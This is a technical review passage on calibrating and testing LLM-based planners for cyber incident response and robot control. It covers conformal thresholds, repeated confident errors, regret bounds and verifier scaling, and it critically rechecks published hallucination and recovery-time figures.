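*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes how to calibrate the shortlist threshold for tasks with many steps. For each calibration task, the method takes the model's score for the correct action at each step and keeps only the lowest. It then sets the threshold from the ranks of these lowest scores. If the lowest such score in a new task is above the threshold, the correct action is on the shortlist at every step. A 95% guarantee therefore covers the whole plan, whereas separate guarantees for each action would have to be combined using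 the union bound.

With this guarantee, the planner asks for help more often as tasks get longer. The lowest of fifty scores tends to be lower than the lowest of five, so longer tasks lower the threshold and leave more actions on the shortlist. CoFineLLM trains the model to give wrong actions lower scores, which shortens the lists without changing the guarantee.

An incident planner cannot use this method directly. The robot chooses from a finite list of known skills applied to known objects, while the incident planner writes free text, and the correct action may not be among its candidates. The guarantee also assumes that the person picks the right action from the list.

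A robot with a 95% guarantee over all tasks can also be right less than 95% of the time when it acts alone. If it acts alone on 10% of tasks, the 5% of tasks that may fail could all be among them, and half of the tasks it does alone would fail. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a certificate holds for 95% of all cases but fails on every case in a selected minority.

### When calibration cases stop matching

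The rank argument assumes that the new set of candidates could have been one of the calibration sets. The 100 calibration sets came from example incidents, and the model might be confidently wrong about a new kind of attack. Suppose 10% of the calibration cases were of this kind and passed 40% of the time, while the rest passed 1.1% of the time. The average would be about 5%, but the rate would be 40% during a wave of such attacks.

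Each decision within an incident also depends on earlier actions and predicted states. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that this dependence makes the assumption behind conformal methods less plausible in sequential settings. Calibrating on whole incidents, as the robot planners do with whole tasks, avoids part of the problem.

Regeneration breaks the match with the calibration data more directly, because from the second round on, the prompt contains feedback that the first-round prompts lacked. This feedback can make the candidates more alike, which raises the agreement even if they are no better. A developer would need separate calibration sets for later rounds, generated with feedback in the prompt.

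Each round also gives a hallucinated selection another chance to pass, as repeated tries at a whole plan do. For a fixed number of checks m, *Dual-Frontier* recommends calibrating each check at κ/m. Calibrating ten rounds at 0.5% each requires at least 199 calibration sets, about twice as many as the planner had.

### Confident mistakes

The agreement check is weakest when the model makes the same mistake every time. If all N candidates are copies of one wrong action, their predictions will usually agree. Predictions can also agree when the candidates differ, because three different useless commands all leave the same amount of work to do.

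Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated wrong answers that came back every time from those that varied. They tested a standard detection method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. Its score was the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors.

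Among models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models in the same family made fewer errors that varied, but they repeated the same errors about as often or slightly more often. If this pattern holds for newer models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Letting different models discuss the answer does not remove the problem. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three models debate multiple-choice questions. Of the questions on which the models first disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. A conformal check on the models' stated probabilities flagged 81.9% of all the unanimous wrong answers for human review, and simple thresholds on the same probabilities did about as well. This worked because the models still put some probability on other answers, which made their stated probabilities more informative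 than their agreement.

### What the regret bound guarantees

A limit on acting wrongly says nothing about whether the planner will ever find a good action. For this, Hammar and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total time lost by testing worse actions instead of the best one. After K rounds of feedback on a single decision, the expected regret is at most

C√(|A| K ln K),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. The bound grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

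The proof treats the actions as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player learns by trial which of several slot machines pays best. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The proof assumes that the language model does exactly this, selecting each action with the correct posterior probability that it is optimal. It also assumes that the feedback is a number that, on average, equals the time the action saves.

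The bound depends most on the first assumption. A model that keeps proposing Linux commands after a test has shown that the server runs Windows is not sampling from the correct posterior, so the bound does not apply to it. The experiments also used written explanations of why an action was effective or ineffective as feedback, rather than a number.

Even if both assumptions hold, the bound takes longer to become informative as the number of possible actions, |A|, grows. With C = 1 and |A| = 10, the values the paper plots, the bound allows a regret of 24.5 after 20 rounds. If the best action saves one step and a useless one saves none, regret cannot exceed 20 by then, so the bound adds nothing. It becomes informative at 36 rounds with 10 possible actions, and after more than 9,100 rounds with 1,000. Ten-word instructions drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words give 10^30 possible texts. Many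 of these mean the same thing, and a model can learn about similar actions from one test, but the bound does not take this into account. In practice, Hammar and colleagues suggest interrupting the process if it does not converge within 2 to 10 rounds.

They also conclude that the candidates eventually converge on the best action if it is unique. But the planner stops at the first set of candidates that passes the threshold, which may appear long before then and contain copies of a wrong action.

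### The February 2026 experiments

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets, running each evaluation with five random seeds. The planner, built on a model with 14 billion parameters, had an average recovery time of 12.02 actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models from 2025, averaged 16.21.

Removing the abstention step raised the hallucination probability from 0.02 to 0.06. Removing both the lookahead and the learning from feedback raised the average recovery time from 12 to 21 actions. The measured regret levelled off after eight rounds of feedback.

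The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of these requests were unnecessary. A strict agreement threshold would produce unnecessary requests whenever the simulator correctly separates a useful candidate from useless ones. Each unnecessary request adds a delay during an attack.

The 5% limit applies to the share of hallucinated selections that pass, while the measured 2% is the share of all decisions that end in a hallucinated action. The 2% therefore doesn't confirm the limit, especially since the rate was only 6% without abstention. If 6% of first selections are hallucinated and at most 5% of those pass, first attempts should produce a hallucinated action in at most 0.3% of decisions. The measured rate is almost seven times higher. Later rounds may explain the difference, since they give errors more chances to pass, or hallucinated selections may have passed more often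 in the test than in the calibration set.

The feedback to the planner also showed whether its preferred action worked. Part of the planner's lead over the larger models may come from this information rather than from how it plans.

### Why outside evidence can correct a shared error

Once the prompt is fixed, extra candidates reveal more about the model but nothing new about the network. In the earlier example of the Windows server mistaken for a Linux machine, suppose the model puts 90% probability on Linux, and a query to the server gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the query returns "Windows", Bayes' rule reduces the probability of Linux from 90% to

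(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3%.

With that result in the prompt, the next candidates come from a different distribution, which may have a much lower h.

The evidence has to come from a source that does not share the error. A digital twin built from the same wrong description would also run Linux, and the Linux command would pass its test. A second model can help if its mistakes differ. Tan and colleagues improved their error detector in nearly every test by adding signals from inside a second model. They also found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. This overlap is much smaller than in the multiple-choice studies of correlated errors, where two models had only a few wrong answers to choose from.

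Web searches are another source of outside evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge model search the web when it was unsure about an answer, then accept or abstain under a second threshold. They calibrated the two thresholds together to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target. With a 20% target, searching raised the share of accepted verdicts from 7% to 82% in one setting. In 14% to 29% of cases, the search made the judge less certain, and the second threshold could then reject the verdict. When they repeated the searches three months later, most of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target. Their guarantee strictly covers only thresholds fixed in advance, so they also report a more conservative version that corrects for trying many threshold pairs.

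All these methods gather evidence only when the model seems unsure. If a planner's candidates all share the same confident mistake, they will pass the agreement check, and the planner will never run the test that would have exposed it. One remedy is to test a random share of the actions that pass, which also provides labels for estimating how many of them are hallucinated. Another is to test every action that cannot be undone, however much the candidates agree.

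Gao and colleagues' planner predicts which security alerts should follow an action and compares them with the alerts that arrive. If they differ, the planner revises its assumption about the attacker's tactics and plans again, regardless of the model's confidence. This comparison can expose a mistake that all the candidates share, but only after someone has carried out the action, which is too late if the action wiped the only copy of the evidence.

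## Testing a claimed bound against measured failure rates

If every case has the same h, the candidates are independent, and the planner always chooses a good candidate when there is one, its failure rate is exactly h^N. With h = 0.2, the planner should fail 20%, 4%, 0.8% and 0.16% of the time with one, two, three and four candidates. These rates lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because each extra candidate divides the rate by five. If the measured rates deviate from that line, at least one of the three conditions does not hold.

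### The incident planner's experiments

Hammar and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model with N = 3 and M = 3 on logs from 25 incidents and five false alarms. The incidents come from four public datasets. They ran each evaluation with five random seeds and compared the generated actions with a reference response for each incident. As before, an action with unnecessary steps counts as two units of time instead of one. Recoveries that never finish are counted separately as failures.

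The table gives the average recovery times from the NDSS version. The last column shows the best of three much larger 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1) on each dataset.

| Dataset | Planner | Same model without planning | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 17.31 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 16.20 | 12.71 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 25.18 | 15.53 |
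| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 24.81 | 16.71 |
| Average | 13.46 | 20.87 | 16.21 |

Planning helps. Without it, the small model is slower on average than each of the three larger models. But removing the planning step removes both the extra candidates and the rollouts, so this comparison does not separate their effects.

The planner's lead over the larger models comes mostly from one dataset. On CSLE-IDS-2024 it is 26% faster than the best of them, compared with 7% on AIT-IDS-V2-2022 and almost nothing on the other two. CSLE-IDS-2024 includes the SambaCry and Shellshock attacks and an exploit of CVE-2015-1427. Hammar and colleagues also ran all three on their own test network to produce the first examples for training the model. The logs may differ, but the model's training covered these attacks, so the results on this dataset are weak evidence of how the planner handles unfamiliar ones.

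### A slower decline than the formula gives

In their preprint, Hammar and colleagues measured the hallucination rate for one to four candidates, using 30 sampled actions, and plotted it alongside the 99% bound. They report that the bound falls exponentially with the number of candidates, N, while the measured rate falls roughly linearly. They infer that the conditions of their first proposition, which guarantees that the planner finds a good candidate if there is one, are not fully met, and they point to the small number of rollouts, M = 3.

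The NDSS version leaves out this passage and adds a second measured curve, with M = 10. Hammar and colleagues report that the extra rollouts lower the hallucination rate. They describe the bound as valid for all the measured points but not tight.

The bound holds up to N = 4, but this is weak support for the theory because the bound is far above the measured failure rates when N is small. With the earlier margin of 27.7 percentage points for 30 labels, an observed share of 20% would give a bound of 47.7% for one candidate, 10.9% for three, 5.2% for four, and 0.06% for ten. A planner whose failure rate never drops below 3% could therefore stay within the bound at N = 4 and far exceed it at N = 10.

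Thirty actions are also too few to establish the shape of a curve. Each hallucinated action adds 3.3 percentage points to the measured rate. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 5.5 points.

### Three explanations for the slow decline

Too few rollouts would slow the decline, but so would unequal difficulty or bias in the simulator. The next table compares invented examples of each, all starting from a 20% failure rate with one candidate.

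- **Unequal difficulty:** h is 0.05 in 80% of incidents and 0.8 in the rest, and selection is perfect.
- **Noise:** h is 0.2 in every incident, a useful action saves one step, and rollout lengths have a standard deviation of 3.
- **Bias:** 4% of candidates are useless actions that the simulator ranks above everything else. Another 16% are useless actions that it always recognises.

| Cause | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 3 candidates, but 10 rollouts each |
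|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the formula h^N) | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.00001% | 0.8% |
| Unequal difficulty | 13.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Noise, 3 rollouts each | 14.9% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Bias | 10.4% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 33.5% | 11.9% |

With three candidates, the three causes produce failure rates too similar to distinguish in an experiment with 30 actions, but with ten candidates they are easy to distinguish. All three examples would also exceed the 99% bound by the fourth candidate. The measured rates did not exceed it, so the real effects were probably milder than in these examples.

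Three further measurements separate the causes even at a small N:

- **Whether a good candidate was available.** If difficulty is the only problem, every failure is a decision with no good candidate. Noise and bias also produce failures in which the planner passed one over.
- **What happens when M rises.** More rollouts reduce failures from noise. They leave failures from unequal difficulty unchanged, and can make failures from bias more frequent.
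- **Whether the same failure recurs.** With noise, repeating the rollouts for the same candidates often changes the winner. A biased simulator keeps picking the same useless action. Unequal difficulty shows up as failures concentrated in a few incidents.

The improvement from M = 3 to M = 10 is evidence that noise is part of the explanation, as the authors suspected, but it doesn't rule out the other two explanations. Planning shortened recovery by 18% on CTU-Malware-2014 and 50% on CSLE-IDS-2024, so its benefit varies between kinds of incident. These averages can't separate the effect of harder incidents from that of less accurate simulations.

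### A rough check on the published averages

The preprint's ablation also includes the share of ineffective actions, which the NDSS version reports only for the full planner. The average is 8.4% with planning and 15.9% without. If a single candidate were hallucinated 15.9% of the time, three independent candidates would all be hallucinated 0.159³ ≈ 0.4% of the time, which would be the failure rate with perfect selection. The measured 8.4% is about 20 times higher.

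A weakness of this comparison is that ineffective actions include useful ones with unnecessary steps. The selection rule is designed to remove those only when they lengthen the predicted recovery, so part of the 8.4% may be unrelated to hallucination.

The percentages of ineffective actions may also be mislabelled. Subtracting them from the recovery times gives between 4.6 and 5.5 in all 35 distinct rows of the preprint's results, across every method and dataset. Such a steady difference makes sense if the figures are counts of wasted time units and a typical incident needs about five useful actions, but there is no reason to expect it if they are percentages. A count also fits the size of the recovery times better. The reference plan for the ransomware incident has six actions, and wasting 8.4% of them would bring the recovery time to about 6.5 units, not 13.

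If the figures are counts, the planner wastes 8.4 of 13.46 time units, or 62%, compared with 76% without planning. If each unit is one action, three independent candidates with perfect selection would reduce 76% to 44%. The measured 62% is 1.4 times that prediction, compared with 20 times under the other reading. The measured rate is too high either way, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on what the column means.

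The reported share of failed recoveries on CSLE-IDS-2024 is 0.44%, which raises a similar question. If each of the 30 cases ran once per seed, there would be 150 runs, and a single failure would already be 0.67%. The averages must therefore rest on more runs or a different denominator. Publishing the raw counts would settle both questions.

### A procedure for testing a bound

1. **Fix the claim first.** Write down the event, the kinds of case, N, M and the bound before running the test. Label the test cases without knowing which candidate the planner selected, and do not reuse the labels that produced the estimate of h.

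2. **Label a pool of candidates for each decision.** With 30 labelled candidates per decision, the earlier formula C(c, N)/C(n, N) gives the all-bad probability for every N up to 30. The planner can then select from random subsets of the same pool, so one set of labels covers the whole curve.

3. **Vary N and M separately.** Raise N with M fixed, then M with N fixed, and go well beyond the values intended for use. In the example with noise, going from 3 to 10 rollouts lowers the failure rate from 12.8% to 8.2%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 700 independent decisions at each setting. Using the same candidates at both settings reduces that number.

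4. **Plot the failure rate against N on a logarithmic scale.** Equal difficulty and perfect selection give a straight line. A curve that flattens points to hard cases or selection errors, and one that turns upwards points to a biased verifier. If the curve becomes straight only when N is also on a logarithmic scale, the decline is a power law.

5. **Split the failures.** For each one, record whether the planner had a good candidate. The two shares correspond to the two terms of the original sum, and they call for different remedies.

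6. **Report rates per case.** An average does not show whether the failures are concentrated in a few incidents.

7. **Hold out whole kinds of case.** For an incident planner, this means attacks and systems that appear in neither the training data nor the sample used to estimate h. Random splits of one dataset leave near-copies on both sides.

8. **Use enough trials.** Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,740.

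The trials in the last step must be independent draws from the cases that the bound covers. Running each of 25 incidents with five seeds shows how much the planner's results vary between seeds, but it still tests only 25 incidents. Even if the planner never failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 11% of incidents like these.

### Robots that sample and check movements

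Researchers can reset a robot simulator to the same starting point and try every candidate action, which is hard to do with a real computer network. Robotics therefore has some of the most direct measurements of whether the candidates included a good action.

*PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) carried out every candidate from a set of starting states in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. A single candidate succeeded in 76% of the states, and at least one of eight succeeded in 86%. If all states were equally difficult, eight independent candidates would all fail in about one state in 90,000, but they all failed in 14%. In those states, even a perfect verifier would have had no successful candidate to choose.

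They attribute this to candidates sharing an approach. If the controller has settled on reaching for an object from the wrong side, new samples mostly repeat that choice with small variations. In their data, resampled candidates differed in only 18% of their tokens.

Their remedy is to train the controller to generate each candidate from a different internal plan. Four such candidates included a successful one in 88.8% of states, a higher share than with eight ordinary samples. With eight candidates from different plans, the share of five-task sequences the robot completed rose from 56.9% to 69.9%, compared with at most 64.9% for ordinary resampling. One comparison used the same trained model and the same random numbers and changed only whether the plans differed, so the extra gain comes from the different plans. On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 51 of 54 trials on two tasks with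 two possible solutions, compared with 40 of 54 for a standard controller. It had no clear advantage on a task with only one solution.

Earlier robot studies show how much the verifier matters. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) generated 10,000 actions for each of 1,000 recorded situations and measured how far each action was from the demonstrated one. It first assumed an oracle, an imaginary verifier that always picks the closest action, and found that the error fell roughly as a power of the number of samples. For the controller OpenVLA, 10,000 samples reduced the error by 59.3%. If the whole decline followed one power law, each tenfold increase in samples would cut the error by about 20%.

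An oracle, which always picks the best candidate, can get good results even from a poor generator. When it chose from more than 100 completely random actions, its choice was better than OpenVLA's single attempt. An oracle curve measures how good the best candidate is, and a real planner may achieve little of the same improvement.

With the verifier that Kwok and colleagues trained, 64 samples reduced OpenVLA's error by 21%. An older verifier, V-GPS, reduced it by 6%, and its results got worse beyond eight samples, as happens with a biased verifier. On a real robot, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. In simulation, Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of candidates and reported the best result for each task. This is reasonable for showing what a method can do, but it makes the results too favourable for testing a bound.

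Sampling more from the same source soon stops helping. MG-Select, another method that Zhang and colleagues cite, succeeded in 48.1% of tasks with four samples and 48.4% with 64. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* that more varied candidates can help. Rewording the instruction for different candidates gave an oracle better actions to choose from than repeatedly sampling with the same wording, and combining the two worked best. With a verifier trained to judge whether a movement matches the instruction, their method improved results on real-world tasks by 45 percentage points.

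A failure rate averaged over all decisions can also make a planner look safer than it is, because at many moments nearly every candidate movement is fine. A test could separately report the failure rate in states where the choice between candidates matters most. *DiVeR* (2026) describes a verifier whose training concentrates on such states, which it identifies by how much the candidates' internal representations differ. This verifier raised the success rate by 4.6% over a verifier built on a vision-language model.

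### Language models that check their own actions

The incident planner's language model judges its own proposals. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati compared self-checking with checks by a sound external program, which accepts only correct solutions. They gave GPT-4 number puzzles, graph-colouring problems and formal planning problems. Its performance collapsed when it criticised its own answers and improved substantially with the external checker. Simply asking again after each rejection kept most of the improvement, as expected when f is zero.

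GPT-4 is long out of date, but a recent experiment found a similar gap between a model's proposals and its ability to judge them. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that completes computer tasks by typing commands. At each step, TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, proposed several commands, and a verifier chose one before anything ran. The table shows the share of runs that completed their task, which was 50.0% without a choice of candidates.

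| Verifier | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, choosing from the whole list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing candidates in pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on the stronger model's comparisons | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from the whole list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The same small model proposed the candidates in every row, and GPT-5.6 Sol could only pick from them. Useful commands must therefore often have been available when TMAX-9B chose a worse one. Passing over a good candidate, the second term of the sum, accounts for a large part of this agent's failures.

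The percentages are consistent with 98 tasks run three times each, or 294 runs. If so, the results for four and eight candidates differ by five runs in the first row and one run in the second. Neither difference is evidence that the extra candidates helped.

How the model compared candidates mattered more than how many it had, but pairwise comparison takes much more computation. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 calls, while choosing from a list takes one. The verifier's output for a whole run grew from about 600 tokens to 126,000.

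Kang and colleagues also examined where the trained verifier still disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had another model identify the clear mistakes. About two thirds of these mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. The incident planner's simulator has to make the same kind of prediction. Agreement on the best candidate also fell from 68% in the first four steps of a run to 54% in steps 17 to 32. A test that samples only first actions would miss this decline.
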